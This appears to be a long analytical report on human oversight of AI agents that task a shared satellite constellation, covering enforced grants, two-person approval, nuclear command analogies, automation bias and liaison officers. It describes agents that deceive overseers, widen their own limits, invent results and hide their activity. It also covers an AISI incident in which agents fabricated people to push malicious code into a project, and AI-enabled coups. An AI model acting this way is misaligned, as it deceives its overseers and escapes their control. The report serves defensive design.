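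Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended or gives its overseers false information. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true.

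Accountability risks make it harder to find out what happened after an error. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the details and a third carries it out, investigators may be unable to tell which of them caused the error.

Many of the recommended controls begin with identity. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, and operators should keep a registry of approved agents and their roles, with no access for agents missing from it. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged action, and a central service should confirm that it still has permission. It should also receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. These checks would have stopped the customer-support agent from relying on an old answer. They would also let the partners cancel the scheduler's grant at any time, with effect from its next request.

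The agencies also recommend separate roles called Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, names that suggest one agent plans, one gathers information and one acts. In the constellation, the Reader could handle the free-text comments on request forms, where someone might plant instructions, without being able to act on them. The Actuator would accept only proposals in a fixed format that had passed the checkpoint. The agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges. An agent could delegate a task without specific approval only if the delegation had an expiry time and left a record of who granted what to whom.

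The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. But they warn that a single compromised agent can exploit the mechanisms agents use to reach consensus, so approval by agents alone seems a weak protection for a satellite.

Finally, agents should run in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log. The checkpoint, or another program outside the scheduler's control, should log the scheduler's actions.

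The agencies give no trial or field data on how far any of these controls, such as unique identities, expiring delegations or separate roles, reduce unauthorised actions. They also write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The case for the controls rests on engineering logic and long experience with people and conventional software. It is strongest for controls that work however the agent behaves, such as keeping the signing key away from it, and weaker for those that depend on recognising bad behaviour, such as the trust scores and filters for planted instructions that the agencies also suggest.

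### How much a grant can cost

With an enforced limit, the partners can calculate the most they can lose without having to predict what the scheduler will do. Twelve satellites provide 288 satellite-hours a day, so a limit of one satellite for six hours caps the loss at 6 satellite-hours, or about 2% of the day's total. As long as the checkpoint works, this limit holds whether the scheduler makes a mistake, follows a planted instruction or falls under an intruder's control.

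The bound applies to each grant, so the partners also need to know how many grants the scheduler can use. The largest possible daily loss, in satellite-hours, is the number of satellites it may divert at once, multiplied by the hours per diversion and the number of diversions per day. If the scheduler can renew its own grant whenever it expires, it can run four six-hour diversions in a row, using 24 satellite-hours, or about 8% of the day's total. The partners have then in effect lost one satellite permanently. If it can also issue itself several grants at once, it can take all twelve satellites all day.

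The partners' standing grant already has part of this flaw. It limits how many satellites the scheduler may divert at a time and for how long, but not how often. The scheduler could start a new diversion the moment the last one ended, without editing its grant or breaking any rule. To restore the 2% bound, the partners could make each grant valid for one diversion, allow one grant per day and require a person to issue any more. The checkpoint should count grants over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day. Otherwise the scheduler could use one grant just before midnight and another just after, and keep a satellite for twelve hours.

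Satellite-hours are an imperfect measure of harm. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes and can see any one place for only a few minutes of that time. Six hours covers about four orbits, and the ministry may have cared only about the pass when a particular ship was due in the strait. The scheduler could divert only 2% of the partners' capacity and still make the ministry miss the ship. The partners can reduce this risk by marking certain passes as unavailable for diversion under any grant.

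### When an emergency needs more than the grant allows

Hard limits can do harm. Suppose a river threatens to flood a town at night and three satellites could map the water, but the checkpoint blocks the use of two because of a rule the partners wrote for ordinary days. People may die because the pictures arrive late. Operators who foresee this may secretly keep a way around the checkpoint, which would be worse than a looser limit because nobody could then calculate the possible loss.

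The partners can meet much of this objection by preparing emergency grants in advance and having people issue them. NIST's list of controls already provides for such arrangements, including temporary and emergency accounts and an audited override of access controls. A flood grant might cover up to three satellites for six hours, only for images of the river basin. It would put at most 18 satellite-hours at risk, or about 6% of the day's total. That is three times the ordinary bound, but the partners would have set it calmly before the emergency.

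The grant would have no effect until a duty officer issued it, and it would expire automatically. The scheduler could hold the text of the grant, report the rising water and recommend issuing it. It must not be able to issue the grant or decide that an emergency exists, because it could then escape its limits by declaring one. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance supports this division by recommending that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

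Issuing a prepared grant could take only minutes, because the partners would already have negotiated its terms. For an imaging satellite, a delay of a few minutes often makes no difference, since the satellite cannot photograph the river until it next passes overhead.

Even with preparation, the partners may face an emergency that none of them foresaw, or be unable to reach anyone with the power to issue a grant. They can name deputies and write a tightly limited general emergency grant, but some delay will remain and will occasionally do harm. Even a prepared grant is too slow when a response must come within seconds to be useful. For a flood, though, the delay seems acceptable if it means the agent cannot widen its own limits. A harder problem is that the duty officer, woken at three in the morning, may know little about the flood beyond what the scheduler has shown her.

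## When a second human approval protects, and when it does not

The partners could also wake a second duty officer. Under two-person approval, an action takes effect only if two authorised people independently approve it. Dual authorisation, in NIST's list of controls, applies the same rule in software. But a second officer would add little on the night of the flood if she saw the same screen and trusted it as much as the first officer did.

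### Three conditions

Two-person approval works only if both approvers can refuse, both understand the action, and their errors are independent, so that whatever misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other.

Any of these conditions can fail even when the form has two signatures. A lieutenant may fully understand a diversion and still sign because the colonel who wants it also writes his appraisals. A night clerk who knows nothing about the strait can refuse but has no reason to. Two experienced officers who rely on the same mistaken cloud report will probably both approve, and each will feel reassured by the other's approval.

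Independence also matters when one approver is dishonest. An insider who wants to take a satellite off the strait must deceive or recruit the other approver, which is much harder if that person works for a different organisation.

### How nuclear forces use the rule

The requirement for a second person is most developed for nuclear weapons. In the United States, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the work, so a guard who is only there to stand in the room does not count. In the underground control centres for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control centre normally has to send the same command.

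Coded locks protect against people who have a weapon but no order. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, which prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Higher headquarters holds the code and sends it to the crew with the order. The lock works only if the code is secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that they would not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied it.

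Authentication protects against false orders. A nuclear launch order contains a code. Two officers compare it with a sealed copy from a safe that neither can open alone. The president carries a card of codes that identifies him to the military command centre.

All these measures apply after someone has decided to launch, and in the United States the president alone makes that decision. He would probably consult his advisers if there were time, but none of them has a vote and the defence secretary has no veto. Two-person approval therefore governs only how the decision is carried out. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a different arrangement in India, where only a political council can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises it.

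A missile crew only has to decide whether the order is genuine, which each officer can easily check independently using the codes. An officer reviewing a request to divert a satellite has to judge whether flood pictures are worth a gap in the watch on the strait. No code can settle that, so the success of two-person approval in missile crews is only weak evidence that it would work for satellite tasking.

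### What governments have promised about AI

In its October 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements and similar ones from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It also gives the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a person is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. Someone "on the loop" can stop an automated action, which otherwise goes ahead. DARPA's Oversight programme, for example, would put its satellite operator on the loop.

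Congress wrote a version of the principle into section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy law. The section declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", according to the copy in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. This policy statement does not ban anything. Like the two-person rule, it applies to carrying out the president's decision and does not address how he reaches it.

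The Trump administration reaffirmed the pledge in May 2026, in a report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but dropped the 2022 text's reference to "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but the older wording gave an official a firmer basis for insisting that a person do a particular job.

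In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House passed its own version on 22 July, but the Senate had not begun debating the committee's draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The ban was not yet law, because Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text in mid-November, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes.

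### Why critics want more than a human in the loop

The pledges leave the most important terms undefined. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control but have not specified which actions must stay in human hands. A requirement for a human in the loop also does not settle what that person must do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked whether the person may simply carry an algorithm's recommendation to the president or must understand the data and form her own judgement.

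They also showed that a single word can influence an analyst's judgment. Suppose an AI system has been trained to detect signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. An analyst may look for more evidence if the system reports "fueling", whereas "preparing to launch" gives her a conclusion that the images may not support. The scheduler could have the same effect on a duty officer by describing the watch on the strait as "routine".

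Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven and then the Pentagon's AI centre, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI outside the nuclear system, such as software for intelligence analysis or conventional targeting, can shape a leader's picture of a crisis without the leader knowing that AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without that disclosure, a leader would not know to discount the AI's contribution, and in a real crisis she may have no time to ask about it.

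It is hard to say how close this danger is. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that experts at a February 2025 workshop said AI was already in parts of the US system, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since the workshop counted older programs that follow fixed rules as AI. The participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging where AI belongs in these systems.

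*Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, Arms Control Association, 2024) proposes a "firebreak" between early-warning systems and the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a false alarm from automatically leading to a launch order, but it would not help if the person passed the alarm on without questioning it.

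### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose someone requests a diversion that the partners should refuse, and each of two approvers has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the probability that both approve is *p*². If *p* is 5%, that is 0.25%, or one bad request in 400.

Real approvers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when one person's error tells you nothing about the other's and 1 when they always err together. The probability that both wrongly approve is then:

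*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The added term is the covariance of the two errors, which is how much more often both approvers err together than they would if their errors were independent. With *p* at 5% and *r* at 0.3, it is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.425%. Adding the original 0.25% gives 1.675%, which is 6.7 times the rate for independent approvers. If *r* is 1, the rate is 5%, and the second approver catches none of the first approver's errors.

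For the constellation, suppose that two of the 40 larger diversions each day are bad, or 730 a year. One approver would let through about 37 of them. Two independent approvers would let through about two, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would let through about 12. The second approver still helps in that case, but anyone who assumed independence would expect only about a sixth of the failures that occur.

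When both approvers read the same AI summary, their errors become more correlated, even if the summary is rarely wrong. Suppose the summary hides the problem in one bad request out of 20, and each approver has a 57% chance of approving a bad request when the problem is hidden and a 2.3% chance when it isn't. Each approver's overall error rate is still about 5%, so an audit of either person alone would find nothing unusual. But both approve about 1.675% of the bad requests, the same as with a correlation of 0.3, and the summary hid the problem in about 97% of those cases.

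A second approver can also make the first less careful, since each may assume the other will catch any mistake. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3 and each person's error rate rises from 5% to about 13%, two approvers let through as many bad requests as one careful approver would. If error rates rise further, two-person approval lets through more bad requests than one careful approver, even though it looks stricter.

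Requiring two approvals also blocks more good requests, because either person can refuse. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of good requests and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. During a flood, some of those refusals could lead to deaths.

### Making errors more independent

The partners can lower the correlation between the approvers' errors by giving the approvers different evidence. The US military does this for missile warnings through a practice it calls dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sensing methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars, to confirm an attack. A fault that causes a satellite to falsely detect a missile is unlikely to cause the same error in a radar.

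Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, used the same kind of check in 1983. A partly automated early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Petrov thought the number was suspiciously low for a real attack, and ground radars had detected nothing, so he correctly reported a malfunction. His case is good evidence that a person can correct a machine, but he had a second source and a reason to doubt the first, and an officer who has only the scheduler's summary lacks both.

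Depp and Scharre ask whether the military should also require two AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, to agree before it relies on either in nuclear operations. That would probably help against a flaw peculiar to one model, but two models may still learn the same mistake from similar data.

For the flood, the partners could give one officer the scheduler's proposal and have the other start from the original requests, the ministry's tasking orders and a weather report that the scheduler did not handle. Each officer would record a decision before seeing the other's. They could also choose approvers from different organisations, because a ministry officer and a disaster official are likely to notice different problems. This takes longer than showing both the same screen, and under pressure people will be tempted to share the summary.

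### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Depp and Scharre note that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the highly automated system and were not effectively in control of it. Technical faults also contributed, so it is unclear how much automation bias contributed to the shootings.

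In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against about 85% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. All 44 had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and medical diagnosis differs from satellite tasking, but it suggests that a short course will not fully protect approvers from being misled by wrong recommendations.

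That trial tested doctors working alone. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, compared pairs with individuals on a simulated flight task. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report, and to follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training people about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. The experiment predates modern AI, and its pairs worked side by side, whereas two-person approval calls for separate judgements. It is still a strong reason not to count two approvers at one console as two checks.

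The problem may grow with time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop noted that people will follow a machine's directions even when they can see reasons not to, and that their skills can fade as they rely on machines. An officer who has approved the scheduler's proposals for a year may no longer be able to plan the satellites' day herself, and would then struggle to recognise a bad plan. The partners could have officers plan some days by hand. They could also occasionally insert a deliberately bad proposal, blocked from reaching any satellite, to measure how often the approvers catch it. Such tests would also let them replace the illustrative values of *p* and *r* in the calculations above with measured ones.

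### How many changes people can review

Suppose a careful review takes three minutes. The scheduler makes 2,000 changes a day, so reviewing each change once would take 100 hours. With two approvers for each change, the partners would need 200 hours of work a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If they assigned only two people, each working one such shift, both would have about 14 seconds to review each change, which is enough to click a button but hardly enough to check whether a ship was due in the strait.

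Reviewing only the 40 diversions that exceed the scheduler's grant takes each reviewer two hours a day. That leaves time to phone the ministry about a doubtful case, though reviewers must be on call around the clock because requests arrive at all hours. Two-person approval therefore seems practical only for these larger diversions.

The other 1,960 changes still need some human attention. Each reviewer could check a random 20 of them every day, which would add an hour to her work. If a fault affected 1% of those changes, a sample of 20 would include a faulty one on only about 18% of days, but the chance of sampling at least one over two weeks would be about 94%. Sampling can therefore uncover a persistent fault if the reviewer recognises it, but it comes too late to stop any particular diversion.

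### Who should draw the line

The choice of which changes need two approvals matters at least as much as the approvals themselves. The scheduler should not make that choice, for the same reason that it should not declare its own emergencies. Nor should its supplier, which benefits from a product that seldom interrupts users, or the reviewing officers, who benefit from a lighter workload. Both can supply evidence about errors and workload, but neither would bear the loss of the satellite.

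The defence ministry, the disaster agency and the ally should agree in writing, before an emergency, when a second approval is required. The officials who agree this should be senior enough to answer for the result. If the ministry decided alone, it might demand approval for every satellite over the strait, whereas the disaster agency might exempt every flood. Agreement will be slow and may produce a clumsy compromise, but each partner will have accepted the risk it bears.

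The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons offer a partial model. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before its formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress in writing within 30 days and give its reasons. The three partners could adopt a similar rule requiring whoever suspends two-person approval to promptly explain why to all of them.

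Size alone is a poor basis for deciding what needs a second approval, since even a short diversion can make the ministry miss a ship. Edits to the shared priority table should need two approvals, however small they look. The checkpoint should also add up related diversions. Otherwise the scheduler might split a long diversion into short ones simply because those go through faster.

A lower threshold for approval catches more harmful changes but takes more of the reviewers' attention. If the partners tightened the grant until 200 changes a day needed approval, each reviewer would have ten hours of work a day, and reviews would probably become hasty. The partners would first have to hire more reviewers or let the scheduler make fewer changes. They might also accept that some decisions are too urgent to wait for any approval.

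Even when the threshold for requiring a second approval is sensible and the approvers have enough time, they may lack the information they need. A ministry officer can judge what coverage of the strait would be lost, but she may not know whether the disaster agency needs three satellites or could manage with one.

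## Liaison officers and chains of command as controls

The disaster agency's liaison officer could tell the ministry officer whether the flood needs three satellites or one, because she has seen the river maps and can telephone the people who wrote the request. Her agency sent her to the operations centre to save time and avoid misunderstandings. She also serves as a safeguard against an AI agent, though probably nobody there thinks of her as one. A request that passes every automatic check may still look odd to her. Officers who confirm that an order is genuine before obeying it protect the satellites in much the same way.

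### What a liaison officer can and cannot do

US doctrine gives liaison officers wide access but little power. Under the Air Land Sea Application Center's *JTF Liaison Handbook* (1998), written for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, a liaison officer stays in the chain of command of the organisation that sent her. She may speak to the receiving commander in person, sits in on planning meetings and explains what her own organisation can do, but she can make only the decisions that her own commander has authorised. The handbook went out of use in January 2003, but most of the content of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Commander and Staff Guide to Liaison Function* (2019) comes from it, including the advice to put the limits of the officer's authority in writing.

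Those limits make her a poor target for an impostor. If someone convinces her that the ministry has released its satellites, she can only pass the message on, and the person who receives it may notice that something is wrong. *JP 3-16*, the Pentagon's doctrine for multinational operations, warns against letting liaison officers become "proxy decision makers". If the partners let her approve diversions because it is quicker, an impostor needs to fool only one person instead of two.

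The handbook also does not let a liaison officer's message replace a formal order. In one of its examples, a headquarters tells a liaison officer that part of an operation will start at a different time, and she tells her parent unit. The headquarters must still publish the change as a formal order. The rule was probably meant to prevent confusion, but it also lets the unit receive the news by two routes and notice any discrepancy.

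A liaison officer may also notice what a form leaves out. According to the handbook, people often reveal their real position on an issue in a side conversation or through body language that others would miss on a video conference. This claim rests on professional experience from 1998, and nobody has measured how many bad requests liaison officers catch. In 2019 the Center for Army Lessons Learned was still collecting reports of significant problems in how units chose, trained and used liaison officers, so appointing one does not show that the control works.

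### When the partners have no common commander

The ministry, the disaster agency and the ally have no common superior. *JP 3-16* calls the military version of this a parallel command structure and advises commanders to avoid it if they can, because it usually offers the least control. Where they can't, they should set up a coordination centre and a strong network of liaison officers. If a diversion harms one partner, nobody has the authority over all three to step in, so the partners depend heavily on their liaison officers to deal with it.

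Allies can place forces under each other's command, but they do it openly. In the 1991 Gulf War, France sent a division of about 10,000 troops that at first stayed under French national authority. France agreed to put it under the operational control of an American general from 17 January, the day the air campaign began. Six days later, the general placed an American brigade under the French division's commander. Most of the American units returned to US control soon after the division took its objective.

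Each of these transfers had a date and a commander who could say when it began. Air Force Space Command asked for similar clarity when control of a satellite changed hands, and its instruction included sample letters for the handover. But the scheduler can move a satellite from the ally's use to the disaster agency's by editing the shared priority table, without either government's agreement. A liaison officer who sees the day's schedule may be the first person to notice the change.

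### Company staff on the operations floor

Through the Commercial Integration Cell, commercial satellite companies place representatives, similar to liaison officers, on the floor of the Combined Space Operations Center, a military command post for space operations at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. According to U.S. Space Forces - Space's *CIC Mission*, the cell began as a pilot on 1 June 2015. A wargame the year before had included a similar cell in its operations centre, and information from the companies had reached the military faster. By June 2025, the cell had 17 partner companies (Kitterman, 2025).

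The representatives speak for their companies' control rooms. They share planned manoeuvres, report problems that affect bandwidth and help work out why a satellite is malfunctioning. U.S. Space Force's *Lt. Gen. Schiess discusses critical role of CIC, JCO commercial capabilities* reports that when a communications satellite broke up, the military's first indication was a phone call to the operations floor from the member company that ran the satellite.

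The cell exists to exchange information, but it could also help catch improper requests, although that is not one of its stated purposes. If a military agent asked a company to cut one customer's bandwidth in favour of another's, the company's representative could walk across the room and ask who wanted it. She would also have her employer's commercial interests in mind, so the military could not treat her as neutral.

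### Checking an order and refusing one

Anyone who receives an order has to confirm that it came from someone entitled to give it, and much of this is office routine. Under the US doctrine in *Joint Task Force Headquarters*, a new task force's commander should sign memoranda within 24 hours naming who may collect its message traffic. A liaison officer arriving at a headquarters presents her written instructions or credentials, and everyone involved should understand whose chain of command she belongs to.

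A genuine order can still be unlawful. US service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it plainly directs a crime. An officer told to use the satellites to help massacre villagers would have to refuse. This duty matters most in extreme cases and would seldom help with the constellation, because an order to turn three cameras from a strait to a river is lawful even if it is unwise.

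Officers can catch foolish orders by asking their superiors to confirm them. An officer ordered to leave a strait unwatched can ask whether her superior meant to do that. The question takes a minute, and most superiors would rather answer it than discover the gap the next morning. A conventional program carries out any valid command it receives. An AI agent can ask such questions, but only if its designers or operators have set it up to do so and it recognises that something is odd.

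### Imitating a person

Liaison officers and chains of command often rely on one person recognising another, and AI can now imitate a voice. In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on Signal, a messaging app, under the name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails. The State Department thought the impostor was probably seeking access to information or accounts. The article mentions no recipient who complied.

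None of the five worked for the State Department, so none was receiving an order from a superior. That makes the case more relevant to liaison officers, who also deal with senior people in other organisations. The department could warn its own staff directly, but it had to rely on them to warn others. Its cable suggested that they alert outside partners to fake accounts, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. A liaison officer who has worked with the ministry for two years knows its head of operations by voice, but she should no longer treat a familiar voice as proof of who is calling.

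In the Rubio case, a person apparently decided to deceive people and used AI to do it. An agent may also try deception without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described such behaviour in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

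In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

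AISI had allowed the agents onto the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so conditions were unlike ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how often this behaviour would occur elsewhere.

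The maintainer was well placed to refuse because he or she did not work for the requester, faced no emergency and could examine the code. A duty officer at three in the morning has none of these advantages because the request appears to come from a partner, people may be in danger and she cannot go and look at the river. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other people would have approved the request.

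Supporters invented by an AI agent are a particular problem for anyone who relies on second opinions. An officer who hears the same request from three colleagues will usually take it more seriously, but if one agent wrote all three messages, their agreement gives no extra reason to trust the request. Two-person approval would fail in the same way if an agent could pose as the second approver.

### Sending too many requests, or cutting out the person

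A liaison officer can question requests only while she has time. Suppose she needs ten minutes to telephone a partner and resolve a doubtful request. Checking all 40 of a day's larger diversions would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which just fits into a shift. Now suppose the disaster agency gives its clerks an AI agent that drafts requests, and the number rises to 160. The calls would take 26 hours and 40 minutes, so a desk with one person on duty around the clock could not make them all. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the clerks ask for more when asking is easy.

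According to *JP 3-16*, US forces usually need more liaison staff than they expect or provide. The Air Land Sea Application Center said this is partly because the people best suited to liaison work are often the ones commanders most want to keep for their own operations. It also warned that high workloads lead to serious errors.

A data feed that replaces a liaison officer carries only the fields its designers thought of. The disaster agency's software would send requests directly to the scheduler, which would send back the results. An organisation may be tempted by this arrangement because a feed is faster than a person, works all night and doesn't copy a map reference wrongly. But if there is no field for "the ally has a convoy in the strait", that fact won't reach the scheduler.

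People who pass information between unconnected systems sometimes act as a control without meaning to. In Afghanistan, a US Army liaison team at the headquarters of the NATO-led force passed information between several classified networks that had no direct connection. A common network had been delayed, partly because nations were reluctant to share information. Commanders would have preferred that network, but the team's members could ask what the information they handled was for.

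The partners can share river levels, cloud cover and satellite positions by feed, because a liaison officer adds little to this information. A request that takes a satellite away from another partner should still go through someone who knows both sides, at least when it exceeds the authority granted to the scheduler.

### Keeping a person behind every order

Every order should name the person who originated it, so that the liaison officer knows whom to call. For each of the 40 larger diversions, that person is the official who wants the pictures, and for the other 1,960 changes it is whoever issued the grant that the scheduler is using. Requiring the named person to confirm each request would also slow the flow of requests. Confirming 160 requests at two minutes each would take the disaster agency's staff more than five hours, so the agency would have a reason to send only those that matter.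 Some officials will confirm requests without reading them, and the partners should check for that.

The recipient should then confirm an unusual order through a second channel, such as a telephone call to a number she already had. A number in the message is useless because the impostor may have put it there. A second channel also gives little protection if the same agent can write to both. If all communications fail, the existing assignment should stand until they are restored. Marine Corps University's *Liaison Officers* describes officers whose commanders trust them to make recommendations and estimates when they are out of contact, but such a recommendation should not be enough to authorize the release of a satellite.

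Liaison officers should also have a right to pause a diversion while they call to verify it. Suppose the ally has a convoy due in the strait at half past four. At three o'clock the scheduler proposes to turn three satellites towards the river, and someone who seems to be the ministry's head of operations agrees by voice message. The ally's liaison officer knows about the convoy, which isn't in the request. She pauses the diversion of the two satellites that exceed the grant, rings the ministry's duty desk and learns that the head of operations is asleep and has released nothing. The approvers let one satellite go to the river at once and keep the other two on the strait until the convoy is through.

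She never ordered a satellite anywhere, but her power to pause requests brings her closer to being the proxy decision maker that doctrine warns against. If she could pause the same request repeatedly, she would have a veto. The partners could allow one 15-minute pause per request and require her to record a reason. But if that pause covers a satellite's pass over the river, the agency has to wait for a later one, so it would be sensible to exempt diversions under an emergency grant that a duty officer has already issued.

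Finally, an AI agent's report that a person gave an order should not be enough to make the order valid. An agent may carry an order, translate it or point out that it is overdue, but the recipient should act only if she can trace it to a person through evidence the agent could not have produced. The checkpoint can apply the same test by refusing any larger diversion that lacks the approvers' own signatures. This slows approval, and for some uses, such as defence against an incoming missile, the delay will be too long.

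### Can an agent hold a place in the chain of command?

Some officers would instead bring agents into the chain of command. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop treating agents as tools and organise them under commanders, as it does people. He has run dozens of agents as a hobby since 2023, mainly to buy scarce computer parts before resellers do. He gives them an intent and lets them work out the details, which is how the military taught him to lead. He also wants commanders to qualify agents on real tasks before relying on them, because their abilities are uneven. In one set of tests, an Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

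This is sensible, because a commander who thinks of an agent as a subordinate will probably find out what it can do and give it clear limits, while one who thinks of it as office software may do neither. But his evidence that agents can act on a commander's intent comes largely from his own hobby, where mistakes have much smaller consequences, such as the loss of a graphics card.

The word "command" also suggests a subordinate who can answer for what she did, which an agent cannot do. A human subordinate can explain herself to an inquiry and lose her post, and she knows this when she decides whether to obey. Nichols concedes that placing an agent under orders does not make it answerable, as it would a person, so the commander must own every authority and risk. This seems right, and it limits an agent's place in a chain of command. An agent can carry out tasks at the bottom, for a commander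 who answers for them, but it should not give orders to people from the middle, because they would have no answerable superior until they reached the human above it. If the scheduler tells a satellite crew to turn a camera, the crew should be able to name the official whose order it is.

### When nobody is left to refuse

An agent that obeys perfectly poses a different danger from one that evades the people meant to check it. A leader who wants to misuse the armed forces needs many people to go along, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell someone. If agents do those people's jobs, the leader needs far fewer of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that military and government leaders could fully replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also give the systems secret loyalties. Either way,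 a very small group might seize power, even in an established democracy.

The paper is a forecast about AI that is more broadly capable than people, and no coup using such AI has occurred. Human staff are also an imperfect safeguard, since soldiers have carried out many coups, often while following orders. But a plotter who depends on people, unlike one with obedient AI agents, cannot know in advance who will obey, and each person he approaches may expose him.

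Part of the effect could appear well before AI reaches that level. Transportation Command's tool for summarising the previous day saved its staff hours of work, but fewer people may have read the original reports closely enough to notice something wrong. A command could lose most of the staff who might have objected through a series of sensible savings, without anyone planning a coup.

The paper's remedies include rules for government use of advanced AI, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to plant a hidden loyalty in every system. It does little to constrain a leader who openly commands all the systems, unless some of them will refuse the leader's orders.

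In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argued for designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they serve. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that their argument starts from the law on human agents, such as employees acting for an employer. Human agents must obey the law whatever their employer wants. Otherwise, an employer could profit from harm by having someone else do it. An AI agent without that duty would give the employer the same opportunity.

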